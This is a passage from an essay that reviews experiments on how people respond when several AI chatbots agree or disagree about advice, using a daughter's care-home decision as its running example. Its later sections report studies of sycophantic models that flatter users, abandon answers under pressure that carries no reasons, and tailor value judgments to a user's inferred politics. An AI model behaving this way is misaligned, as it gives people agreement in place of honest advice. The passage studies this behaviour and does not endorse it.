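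She then needs the models' arguments. How much she should trust a verdict depends on how reliable its source is, but she can assess many arguments without knowing that. Suppose the respect answer includes the idea that her father might agree to a trial stay if she promised that he could come home. She can judge that idea whichever model produced it, even if it played no part in how the model reached its verdict. She still has to check any factual claims. Leading models also cite largely the same moral principles, so three answers may contain fewer than three separate lines of argument.

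Other philosophers support this use of advice. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that a person can learn of moral reasons from someone else's testimony and then act for those reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can produce understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett apply a similar distinction to chatbots in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They say that being convinced by a model's reasons can help users grow morally, while deferring to the model can prevent growth.

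Relying only on reasons has a drawback, because people can't always recognize a good one. Hills describes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to see it. When the women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. This is sensible largely because of their experience. The daughter may have a similar reason to trust a friend who has cared for a parent, even if the friend can't fully explain her advice.

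Some proposals for AI moral advisers would build the disagreement into a single system. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes the philosopher Michał Klincewicz's idea for a program that presents arguments from rival moral theories, such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, so that users can change their behaviour for reasons they accept. The paper also warns that an AI system designed to detect moral facts might mistake its own bias for a moral fact. Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that truths about values don't form a neat system, which limits both advisers tailored to one user and those meant for everyone. If so, a single consistent answer may leave out conflicting considerations, and reading several models' answers could reveal some of them.

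Somebody still has to weigh those considerations. *AI as IA* (2025) asks whether people will consult several AI advisers with different goals and perhaps ask a moral adviser to help balance what they hear. If the daughter pasted all three answers into a fourth chatbot and asked it to decide, it would also have to weigh her father's safety against his refusal, and the first three disagreed about how to do that.

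## What do people do when a panel of AIs agrees or splits?

Philosophers can advise the daughter on how to respond when her three models disagree, but finding out how people do respond takes experiments. Most of the experiments below used factual questions, which have right and wrong answers. One used social issues, which are closer to value questions, but its AI agents always agreed. Some of the advice came from real models, and some from simpler programs or numbers the researchers chose.

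### How a judge-advisor study works

Tsuchiya and Baba ran a judge-advisor study, in which participants (the "judges") made a prediction, saw advice and predicted again. The first prediction is needed to distinguish people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it.

Suppose the daughter thinks that a falls alarm won't work in the garden, and an AI tells her that it will. Keeping her answer when the AI is right is called underreliance, and switching when the AI is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers have to count both, because anyone can avoid overreliance by ignoring all advice, or underreliance by always taking it.

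Each participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's study made 50 predictions, all of the same kind. Some read profiles from the US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

The advisers were decision trees that each got 35 of the 50 cases right (70%). A language model, GPT-4o, wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three facts that had influenced the tree most. Participants saw the advisers one at a time and had to pick out the facts each had relied on, so they could not easily skip the advice.

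### One AI, three or five

Of the 348 participants, 260 took part in the comparison of panels of one, three and five AIs. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average.

On the income task, people with one AI averaged 70.6% accuracy and people with three averaged 73.7%. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. These gains are one to two extra correct answers in 50. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from five.

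A participant who copied a single adviser every time would have scored 70%. On the dating task, even people with three advisers to compare scored slightly lower. The advice helped them, but they lost some of the benefit by overruling it when it was right.

People's willingness to change their minds depended more on what they were predicting than on how many AIs advised them. When three AIs advised them and the majority was right, people who had started with the wrong answer switched 65% of the time on income, 48% on dating and 43% on reoffending. One participant said of reoffending, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." The daughter may likewise be less willing to follow advice about her father's freedom than people were to follow advice about strangers' incomes, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

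### What one dissenting AI changes

Tsuchiya and Baba also compared questions on which all three AIs agreed with questions on which one disagreed. The table shows what participants did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Switched to a correct majority: one dissent | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: one dissent |
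|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On every task, when one AI dissented, people were better at resisting the majority if it was wrong but worse at accepting it if it was right.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose it is right on a share q of the questions where it contradicts someone's first answer. A person who reacts as participants did to unanimous panels on the income task will finish with the right answer on this share of those questions:

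0.90q + 0.21(1 − q)

A person who reacts as they did to split panels will finish with the right answer on this share:

0.46q + 0.60(1 − q)

On the income task, the extra caution helps only if q is below about 0.47, meaning the majority is wrong on more than about 53% of the disputed questions. On the other two tasks, the threshold is about 40%. The daughter doesn't know how often the majority is wrong when her models disagree about overriding a father's refusal, so she can't tell whether more caution would bring her closer to the right answer.

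The dissent itself may not explain the whole difference. The trees' actual predictions determined when the panel agreed or split, rather than the researchers assigning this to particular questions, and the trees probably split more often on harder cases. On the income task, even before seeing any advice, participants were less confident about the questions that split the panel.

Each question also had only two possible answers, so when the majority contradicted a participant, the dissenter must have agreed with that participant. People may therefore have kept their answers because the dissenter agreed with them, rather than because disagreement made them think. The daughter's question has at least three answers, and a model that disagrees with the other two may not agree with her either.

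With five AIs, dissent helped less. On all three tasks, people who started with the wrong answer were much less likely to accept the correct one from a three-to-two majority than from a unanimous panel. On the reoffending task, for example, 22% accepted it from a three-to-two majority, compared with 68% from a unanimous panel. But people were reliably better at resisting a wrong three-to-two majority only on the income task. Advice from panels split four to one still improved accuracy on every task, while advice from panels split three to two did not significantly improve it on any.

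Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. That seems plausible, because people treated a three-to-two majority as weaker evidence than a two-to-one majority. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, the two are equally strong, since opposing votes cancel and leave a lead of one vote in each case. On the income task, people who disagreed with the majority switched to it 44% of the time after a two-to-one split and 30% of the time after a three-to-two split.

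Confidence changed more sensibly, rising after unanimous advice, not changing significantly after a four-to-one split, and falling after a two-to-one split. After a three-to-two split, it fell clearly on two of the three tasks. If the daughter's models split, she may at least feel that the question is close.

### Evidence or social pressure?

People may conform to a majority because it seems likely to be right or because dissent is uncomfortable. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after a group had unanimously given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group in 37% of trials on average. It is less clear that people would feel uncomfortable disagreeing with a group of decision trees.

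Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants said they felt pressure to agree with the AIs. One wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along." Others described the AIs' answers as a vote and changed their own for that reason. But the average pressure rating was below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often. Only three of the 18 correlations they tested were statistically significant, and one would be expected by chance. The evidence for social pressure in this experiment is weak, and most participants probably treated agreement as a sign of accuracy.

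The other 88 participants had panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. These human-like features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

The size of the panel may matter more for people's sense that a decision is their own. On the income task, people with three plain AIs rated their initiative at 3.1 out of 6, compared with 3.9 for people with one AI. But people with five rated it 4.2, and the other tasks showed no significant difference, so this result could be a fluke.

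### Agreement that carries no information

Agreement usually goes with accuracy, so researchers have to separate the two to find out what agreement does by itself. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the verdict based on both. The other half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether the separate assessments agreed or conflicted.

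Agreement therefore gave participants no reason to trust the verdict more, but they trusted it more anyway. For cars where the assessments agreed, showing them made people follow correct verdicts more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) and overrule wrong verdicts less often (25%, down from 37.5%). For cars where the assessments conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily have shared a mistake, as could the daughter's three chatbots. Trusting agreement may still be a reasonable habit in ordinary life.

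The car buyers' lack of response to visible conflict is harder to explain, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became more cautious after a split. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a second AI's disagreement reduced people's reliance on the first, whether or not the first was right. One possible reason is that the car buyers always saw an overall verdict, so they may have thought the model had already dealt with the conflict. The daughter gets no overall verdict from three separate chatbots, so her situation is closer to that of the people who had to resolve the split themselves.

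### Groups of agents on social issues

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied topics closer to value questions. They had 94 people discuss whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. Each person talked with one, three or five AI agents, which supported the person's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

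The agents gave the same scripted arguments in the same order, however many agents there were. Five agents took turns, while a single agent made every argument. GPT-4 added only brief replies to what the participant said. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of agents rather than the amount of material.

People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved towards the agents' position by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Facing five such agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than facing one. When the agents agreed with participants, people with five agents became more extreme in their views than people with three, but neither group differed significantly from people with one.

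More people also reported pressure to agree as the number of agents grew. In written answers, one person in the single-agent group mentioned it, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared five agents to "a high school clique". The host, another AI agent that ran the discussion, may have added to this pressure by announcing that the other agents all agreed, which made one participant feel like an outsider.

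Adding agents did not make the arguments seem better. Among people whose view the agents opposed, about a third found the arguments convincing, with no clear trend from one agent to five. Ratings of how much the agents' information had influenced them also did not differ significantly with the number of agents. So three agents seem to have moved people partly by their number, which is worrying if a panel is meant to bring the daughter closer to her considered judgment. If she changes her view because three chatbots agree, and not because she has heard a better reason, she may not be able to defend it a month later.

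Song and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of five agents to reactance, a tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose, but they did not measure it directly. The written answers also fit this explanation poorly, because the share of people who said opposing agents had changed their opinion to some extent rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five. With about 30 people in each group, the apparent drop in effect from three agents to five could be due to chance.

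The topics are also only partly about values. Three agents shifted opinions more than one did on whether violent games promote violence, which is largely a factual question. The number of agents made no significant difference to opinions on whether to allow self-driving cars, which depends more on how people weigh risk against convenience. On both topics, people did feel more pressure from three agents than from one. The most important limit is that the agents never disagreed with each other, so the results apply to the daughter only if her three models all agree.

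### Contradictory answers from one model

Some earlier experiments showed people contradictory answers from a single AI. In *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), 252 people guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages that ChatGPT wrote and the researchers edited. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

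Of the 19 people who guessed correctly and then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. Of the 16 who guessed correctly and then read two wrong passages and one right one, 11 switched. The dissenting passage therefore seems to have kept a few people from switching to the wrong answer. But dissent also seems to have kept some people from correcting a wrong one. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 36 out of 38 switched when every passage was right, compared with 27 out of 38 when one of three passages was wrong. This is the same tradeoff between overreliance and underreliance that Tsuchiya and Baba found, but the evidence here comes from a small number of people and a single question.

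Contradictions also lowered people's opinion of what the AI could do. Their effect on comprehension, which Lee and colleagues measured with three questions about the passages, is less certain. People who read contradictory passages scored about the same as people who read consistent ones. Their scores were higher only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, and the difference was clear for people who read two passages but not three. One of the three questions asked for the main answer, so the score partly measures whether people picked the right country.

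Contradictions within a single answer can also make people more cautious. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI assistant. One answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

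That is a useful reduction, but most people still accepted an answer that its own figures disproved. The contradictions also arose by chance in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not check whether contradictions also put people off good advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the consistency of explanations from an assistant also called Theta affected secondary signs of reliance, but not people's accuracy.

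If one chatbot contradicts itself, the daughter would naturally conclude that it is unreliable. She may react differently if chatbots from two companies contradict each other, because she can conclude instead that one of them is wrong or that the question is hard.

### How much weight a second source gets

When advice is a number, researchers can estimate how much weight people give each source. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played the City Manager Game. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, saw advice, and revised their forecasts. The researchers had chosen this advice in advance and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

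When people saw only the city's AI, their final forecasts put a weight of about 0.65 on its advice and 0.35 on their own first forecast. When they saw both AIs, the weights were 0.37 for the city's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own forecast. Someone who first guessed 400 and then saw 500 from the city's AI and 600 from the personal AI would end at about 493. Adding the personal AI seems to have made people rely less on the city's AI, but about as much as before on their own judgment. However, these weights are averages across everyone, and the rounds with two AIs involved different forecasts from the rounds with one.

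In some rounds, the researchers set the city AI's advice as far from the true number as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the true number was 500 and the personal AI's advice was 560, the city AI's was 440. Anyone who averaged the two would have been exactly right. Liu and Sinchaisri found that this balanced disagreement reduced people's errors compared with ordinary advice but did not eliminate them. With the weights above, someone who started at 400 would end at about 460. A split between advisers can therefore help people even if they don't notice that the truth lies in the middle. But this requires a true number between the two answers, and a value question may not have one.

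People in the game also readily passed up a second opinion. In ten rounds, they could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a short code before a time limit. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters. When it had ten characters and they had eight seconds, they got it in 20%, partly because many tried and failed. Twenty of the 69 people never got it, and three got it every time. Experiments that show everyone a full panel therefore include many people who would not have looked for one.

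### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tested whether people's judgment improves when different real models give them conflicting answers to a value question. Some of the materials for such a test already exist. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, a model wrote four replies, one for each combination of two possible decisions and two competing values. One reply might recommend the promotion because it is an achievement, and another because the money would help the family. Human readers who had not seen the intended labels checked that each reply made its recommendation and reasons clear.

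With replies like these, a researcher could control whether a panel disagrees about what to do, why, or both. Park and colleagues used them to study which adviser people prefer, but did not test whether the advice improved anyone's judgment. A test of that should also include unedited answers from several companies' models, because real disagreements are often less clear-cut.

Participants would first record what they would do, how sure they are, and why. The researchers would then randomly assign them to see one answer, three that agree, or three that conflict. Another group should read one model's account of both sides, matched in length to the three conflicting answers, to separate the effect of disagreement from that of extra material. A final group should answer twice without advice, because people sometimes change their minds on their own.

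Researchers could separate the effect of a majority from the effect of its reasons by using Song and colleagues' method of dividing a fixed set of arguments among advisers. Everyone would read the same four arguments, two for the care home and two for staying at home. In one version, two advisers would each give one argument for the care home and a third would give both arguments for staying. In the other, two advisers would each give one argument for staying and a third would give both arguments for the care home. If more people chose the care home when two advisers favoured it, they would be responding to the number of advisers.

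Scoring the results is the hardest part because, without an answer key, researchers can't classify a change of answer as overreliance or underreliance. They can still test whether people learned the relevant facts and can state the case for the option they rejected. They could also plant a factual error in one AI's answer, such as the claim that moving to a care home prevents falls, and see whether a conflicting answer helps people catch it. It is easy to ask people how confident they are in their decision and how much it feels like their own.

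To measure closeness to considered judgment, the researchers could bring everyone back a few weeks later, give them the same full account of the facts and arguments, and ask again. The group whose earlier decisions were closest to these later views would have been helped most. This measure is flawed because people like to be consistent and may defend their first answers. Asking some participants only at the later session would show how strong that tendency is.

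The test would also have to be large. With 240 people making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more in accuracy. A person can think seriously about only a few dilemmas in one sitting, so a study of value questions would probably need many more people. Some participants should be free to choose whether to open the second and third answers, since the daughter will see several chatbots' answers only if she asks each one.

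## Do people choose the answer that agrees with them?

People who decide which chatbots to ask, and which answer to take seriously, may choose whatever fits what they already think. Psychologists call this habit selective exposure and have studied it since the 1950s, mostly with articles and speeches. More recent experiments used real language models, though the researchers usually had a single model play several advisers. One experiment used factual questions, and most of the others used personal dilemmas or contested opinions.

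### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose articles to read from a list of titles. Half the articles support their position and half oppose it. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether children's development depends mainly on heredity or on environment, then chose which side's speech to hear. Most chose the speech that agreed with them.

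*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with them by 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers call a moderate effect. They convert this to odds of 1.92 to 1, so someone choosing between two articles would pick the one that agrees with them about 66% of the time. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will seek out the other side close to one time in three.

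The preference was about twice as strong on issues tied to people's values, such as abortion or euthanasia (0.51), as on other issues (0.24). By the same conversion, people would choose the agreeable article about 72% of the time on value issues and 61% of the time on the rest. The preference was also stronger among people who were less confident in their position (0.45) than among those who were more confident (0.23). It therefore tends to be strong for people like the daughter, who is half decided and unsure about a question of values.

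People's preference for information that agreed with them weakened most when opposing information was more useful for something they had to do, such as preparing for a debate. In those cases the preference reversed, with an effect of −0.39, but this result rests on only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. Having something to gain from a correct decision, such as a prize, did not reliably weaken the preference, and under one of the two statistical methods, personal stakes appeared to strengthen it. So the daughter's wish to do right by her father may not be enough to make her read the respect answer closely, but she might do so if she knows her brother will argue for it at the weekend.

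The preference also disappeared when the material came from people with no expertise, such as a passer-by giving financial advice. Hart and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a weak opposing argument doesn't threaten anyone. Chatbots usually write fluent, competent-looking answers on every side, so their opposing arguments are unlikely to seem weak.

Most participants in these studies were university students, and half of the data come from 1981 or earlier. The studies also measured what people chose to read, and Hart and colleagues left out research on how much people liked material they had already seen. Their results therefore apply more directly to which chatbot the daughter opens than to what she does once she has three answers.

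### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 293 US adults chose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and the researchers instructed each to reflect its outlets' outlook. Participants saw example outlets for each, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. They picked a bot to check eight political headlines before seeing any of its answers.

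Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. This gap doesn't show that liberals are more selective, since 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, perhaps because they thought its outlets more reliable or knew them better. Compared with moderates, liberals chose it 13 points more often and conservatives 40 points less often. That doesn't show that conservatives are more selective either, because liberals could exceed the moderates' rate by at most 25 points.

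People were much less selective about which verdicts they believed. He and colleagues had participants rate their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a bot. They also ran a companion study that assigned 412 people to use both bots, each on different headlines. In both studies, trust in a true headline rose by about one point after a correct verdict and fell by about one point after a wrong one. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in the study with assigned bots and 0.27 in the study where people chose their bot. The assigned bot's politics made little difference, and the effect appeared mainly for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant.

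So people who would probably not have chosen a bot still followed its verdicts when they had to use it. This makes the choice of bot more important, because it determines which verdict, right or wrong, a person sees. We still don't know what people do when bots conflict, since nobody checked the same headline with both.

Something similar may be happening with commercial chatbots. He and colleagues cite preliminary work on the social network X, where Republicans tended to ask Grok, which its makers promote as "not woke", rather than the more neutral Perplexity. Those questions were also about facts in the news. Few people know how each company's chatbot tends to answer questions about ageing parents, so the daughter would find it harder to choose one in advance that agrees with her.

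### Choosing after reading the answers

Park and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers side by side. For each dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. If a participant scored higher on kindness than on achievement, the researchers inferred that her values favoured the party. The full-match adviser told her to go because being there shows that she cares. The same-decision adviser also told her to go, but gave a different reason, that it would be good for her reputation. The same-values adviser told her to stay at home because caring for a friend also means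 not overextending herself.

| Adviser | Recommends the option the person's values favour | Argues from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Same decision | Yes | No | 29% |
| Same values | No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to consider alternatives, and may welcome an opposing recommendation if it appeals to something they care about. That would be encouraging for anyone who hopes a panel will broaden people's thinking. But the researchers inferred what participants wanted to do from the questionnaire instead of asking them. Someone who generally puts kindness above achievement may still want to skip this particular party, in which case the "opposite" recommendation was the one that agreed with them.

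The design makes this problem worse. Two of the three advisers recommended the inferred option, so people who wanted that option could split their choices between them, while people who wanted the other option had only one adviser who agreed with them. If participants always chose an adviser who recommended what they already wanted, and the questionnaire misjudged what they wanted 40% of the time, the same-values adviser would have received exactly 40% of the choices. The result is therefore compatible with either a preference for being challenged or a preference for agreement.

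The result is also modest, since random choice would have given each adviser about 33%. The preference seemed stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success than in those that set independence against security or convention, so it may depend on the values involved.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close or drafting advice to a friend. The same-values adviser had led the full-match adviser by about 8 percentage points, but on the new tasks the full-match adviser led by 6, a gap small enough to be chance. Participants refused all the advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them.

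The two studies measured different choices, so they don't really conflict. In the study by He and colleagues, participants chose a source for factual questions, knowing its politics but not its answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants read advice on value questions from advisers named only by colour, then chose among them. On the new tasks, Park and colleagues' participants also had to choose without seeing any answers, and agreement then seemed to matter more. That fits with people using agreement as a guide when they can't inspect the advice, but the tasks changed at the same time, so the experiment can't establish it.

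A person could easily do both. The daughter might open only the chatbots she expects to sympathize with her, and still be interested in an answer that uses her own fear of a fall to argue for an alarm and a daily visit. Neither study measured which answer people would act on.

### Agreement with what the person has actually said

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer sycophancy when they can compare it with alternatives. In the study, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then talked briefly about it with three unlabelled AIs. One affirmed the person's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the person's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with different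 instructions.

Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue talking to the affirming AI, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said that it had given objective advice.

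This experiment is the closest of these to the daughter's situation. People brought their own problems and compared several AIs, and the affirming AI agreed with views they had expressed themselves rather than views inferred from a questionnaire. But they chose which AI to keep talking to, which is different from choosing what to do. Someone can enjoy talking to a sympathetic chatbot and then follow the advice of a blunter one, as people do with friends.

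The impartial AI was also less warm than the chatbots most people use. Ibrahim and colleagues passed its replies through the model again to remove any remaining validating language. Some participants may have avoided it because it lacked the usual friendliness, rather than because they preferred flattery to honesty.

Other experiments assigned each person to one AI and asked for ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model 6% to 9% more than a non-sycophantic one. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The differences were similar whether people imagined the chat or had a live one.

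Unlike those studies, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary model with no special instructions for comparison. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was the default, one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic.

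Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences, but a likely reason is that the default was already quite sycophantic. On a benchmark of opinion questions, the default agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

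The version people talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions. However, a larger share of people became less confident after talking to the accuracy-first version than after talking to the default. Losing confidence could be an improvement on a close question, even though people enjoyed the accuracy-first conversations less. If the daughter judges her three chatbots by how satisfied she feels afterwards, she may give a lower rating to the one that did most to show her the question was close.

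If people return to the models that please them and drop the ones that don't, a varied panel could gradually become one that agrees with them. Nobody has followed people's choices among several models for long enough to see whether this happens. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a single AI for three weeks, and those with the affirming AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the impartial one.

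A flattering first answer may also lead people to stop looking for other opinions. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an affirming or an impartial AI. Those who used the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and participants were asked about talking next to a friend, partner or relative, not to another chatbot. Still, someone who feels they have talked enough has less reason to consult either a relative or a second chatbot.

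### Asking until one agrees

The most direct way to misuse several models is to keep asking until one gives the wanted answer. A person who does this may feel she has a second opinion, but the agreement means much less because she kept looking until she found it.

Suppose each chatbot would recommend the care home 80% of the time if the move fitted the daughter's considered judgment, and 40% of the time if it didn't. Suppose also that the chatbots answer independently and that she starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. If she asks one chatbot and it recommends the home, she should be 67% confident that the move fits her considered judgment (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)).

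Now suppose she asks up to three chatbots and stops at the first yes. She will find a yes 99.2% of the time if the move fits (1 − 0.2³), and 78.4% of the time if it doesn't (1 − 0.6³). Someone who knew only that she had found a yes this way should be about 56% confident that the move fits. If the yes came after two noes and she counted all three answers, she should be only 18% confident. But she may forget the two noes and feel as sure as if she had asked only the third chatbot.

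In this example, the extra answers do harm only if she discards them. A person who counts every answer learns more from three chatbots than from one, whatever order the answers come in. The 80% and 40% are invented, and she has no way to find the real figures for a value question, but the point about discarded answers doesn't depend on those numbers.

None of the experiments above measured how often people shop for an answer in this way. The research on selective exposure makes it likely that some do, especially on questions tied to their values. But shopping takes effort, and people in the City Manager Game often passed up a second opinion that required only a few seconds of typing. Many people probably stop at the first answer, whether or not it agrees with them.

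### How follow-up questions erase a disagreement

The daughter doesn't need to look for a fourth chatbot if she can get the first three to agree with her. Conversations rarely end with the first answer, and models often change their answers when a user objects.

Naveed and Fain tested this using factual questions with known answers. A simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer in favour of an incorrect or alternative one. Under this pressure, the default version was accurate 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

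Moral answers are at least as easy to change. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, researchers asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked again with a statement that experts or most people favoured one of them, giving no reasons. On moral questions, models yielded about equally in either direction. They abandoned an answer that matched the benchmark 37.1% of the time when pushed away from it, and switched to the benchmark's answer 36.8% of the time when pushed towards it. On factual questions, the figures were 31.8% and 40.2%.

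Even before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, no better than guessing. But how often they changed their answers under pressure is informative whichever answers were right, because nobody had given them a reason to change.

Suppose the daughter is leaning towards the care home, and two of her three models recommend keeping her father at home for now. She tells each of them that most families would move him. If each of the two switches to the care home 37% of the time, independently of the other, at least one will switch 60% of the time (1 − 0.63²). That gives her a majority for the care home, although she has learned nothing new about her father, his falls or what she owes him.

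That figure could be far too high for the models she uses. When pressed, GPT-4o abandoned a moral answer that matched the benchmark only about 13% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so 68% of the time. If each of her two models switched 13% of the time, she would get at least one to switch about 24% of the time. All nine models are now old, and the two-option format may have made switching easier than it would be in conversation.

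A model that never changed its answer would be no better. If the respect answer overlooked her father's recent habit of leaving the gas on, she should mention it, and the model should reconsider. When the researchers told the nine models to judge independently of what others thought, the rates at which they gave way fell in both directions, to 16.3% and 17.2%. Asking them to reason first raised both rates to about 51%. Neither instruction made the models much better at telling helpful pressure from misleading pressure.

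People can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. Someone who tells one chatbot that the other two disagree with it is reporting a majority, much as the researchers did. She may want the chatbot to defend the minority view, but it may abandon that view instead. The experiment used claims about what experts and people in general think, so the effect of mentioning other chatbots could be weaker or stronger.

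### When every chatbot knows the user

Models can also adjust to a user before she has said anything about the question. Chatbots increasingly retain information from earlier conversations, and users can save details about themselves for later ones. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied whether ChatGPT uses such information to infer a person's politics and adapt its answers.

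Researchers gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. In some tests they entered the opinions as custom instructions, and in others they discussed the topics until ChatGPT stored the opinions in its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations, and asked the same questions from an account with no profile.

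When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended securing borders and supporting families and local communities to the user whose custom instructions expressed Republican opinions. To the user with Democratic opinions, it recommended education for girls and marginalized groups, action on climate change, and human rights. Its choice of news stories was unrelated to the user's politics, and it described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone. So ChatGPT adapted its answers most when the question called for a judgment about priorities.

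This small study of an older model relies mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers. They also measured the word overlap between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to the two Democratic profiles, one in memory and one in custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.24 or 0.25 for pairs of profiles with opposite politics. But each Democratic profile's answers overlapped at least as much with answers to the account that had no profile, and answers to the two Republican profiles overlapped by only 0.23. Sharing a political profile therefore did not reliably make answers more alike, and some of the differences the researchers describe could be chance variation between runs. Their examples show that a profile can shape an answer, but not how often it does.

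When the researchers argued against vaccination and diversity programmes, ChatGPT responded with counterarguments. It stored those opinions only after they directly told it to.

If the daughter has told only one of her three chatbots how tired she is, it may disagree with the others for that reason. Telling all three may remove the disagreement, because each could infer that she wants permission to arrange the move and give it to her. She might then take the agreement of three companies' models as strong evidence, even though they had all been given the same information about her. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent evidence that personalization may make models more sycophantic, though they cleared the chat history after each conversation in their own three-week experiment.

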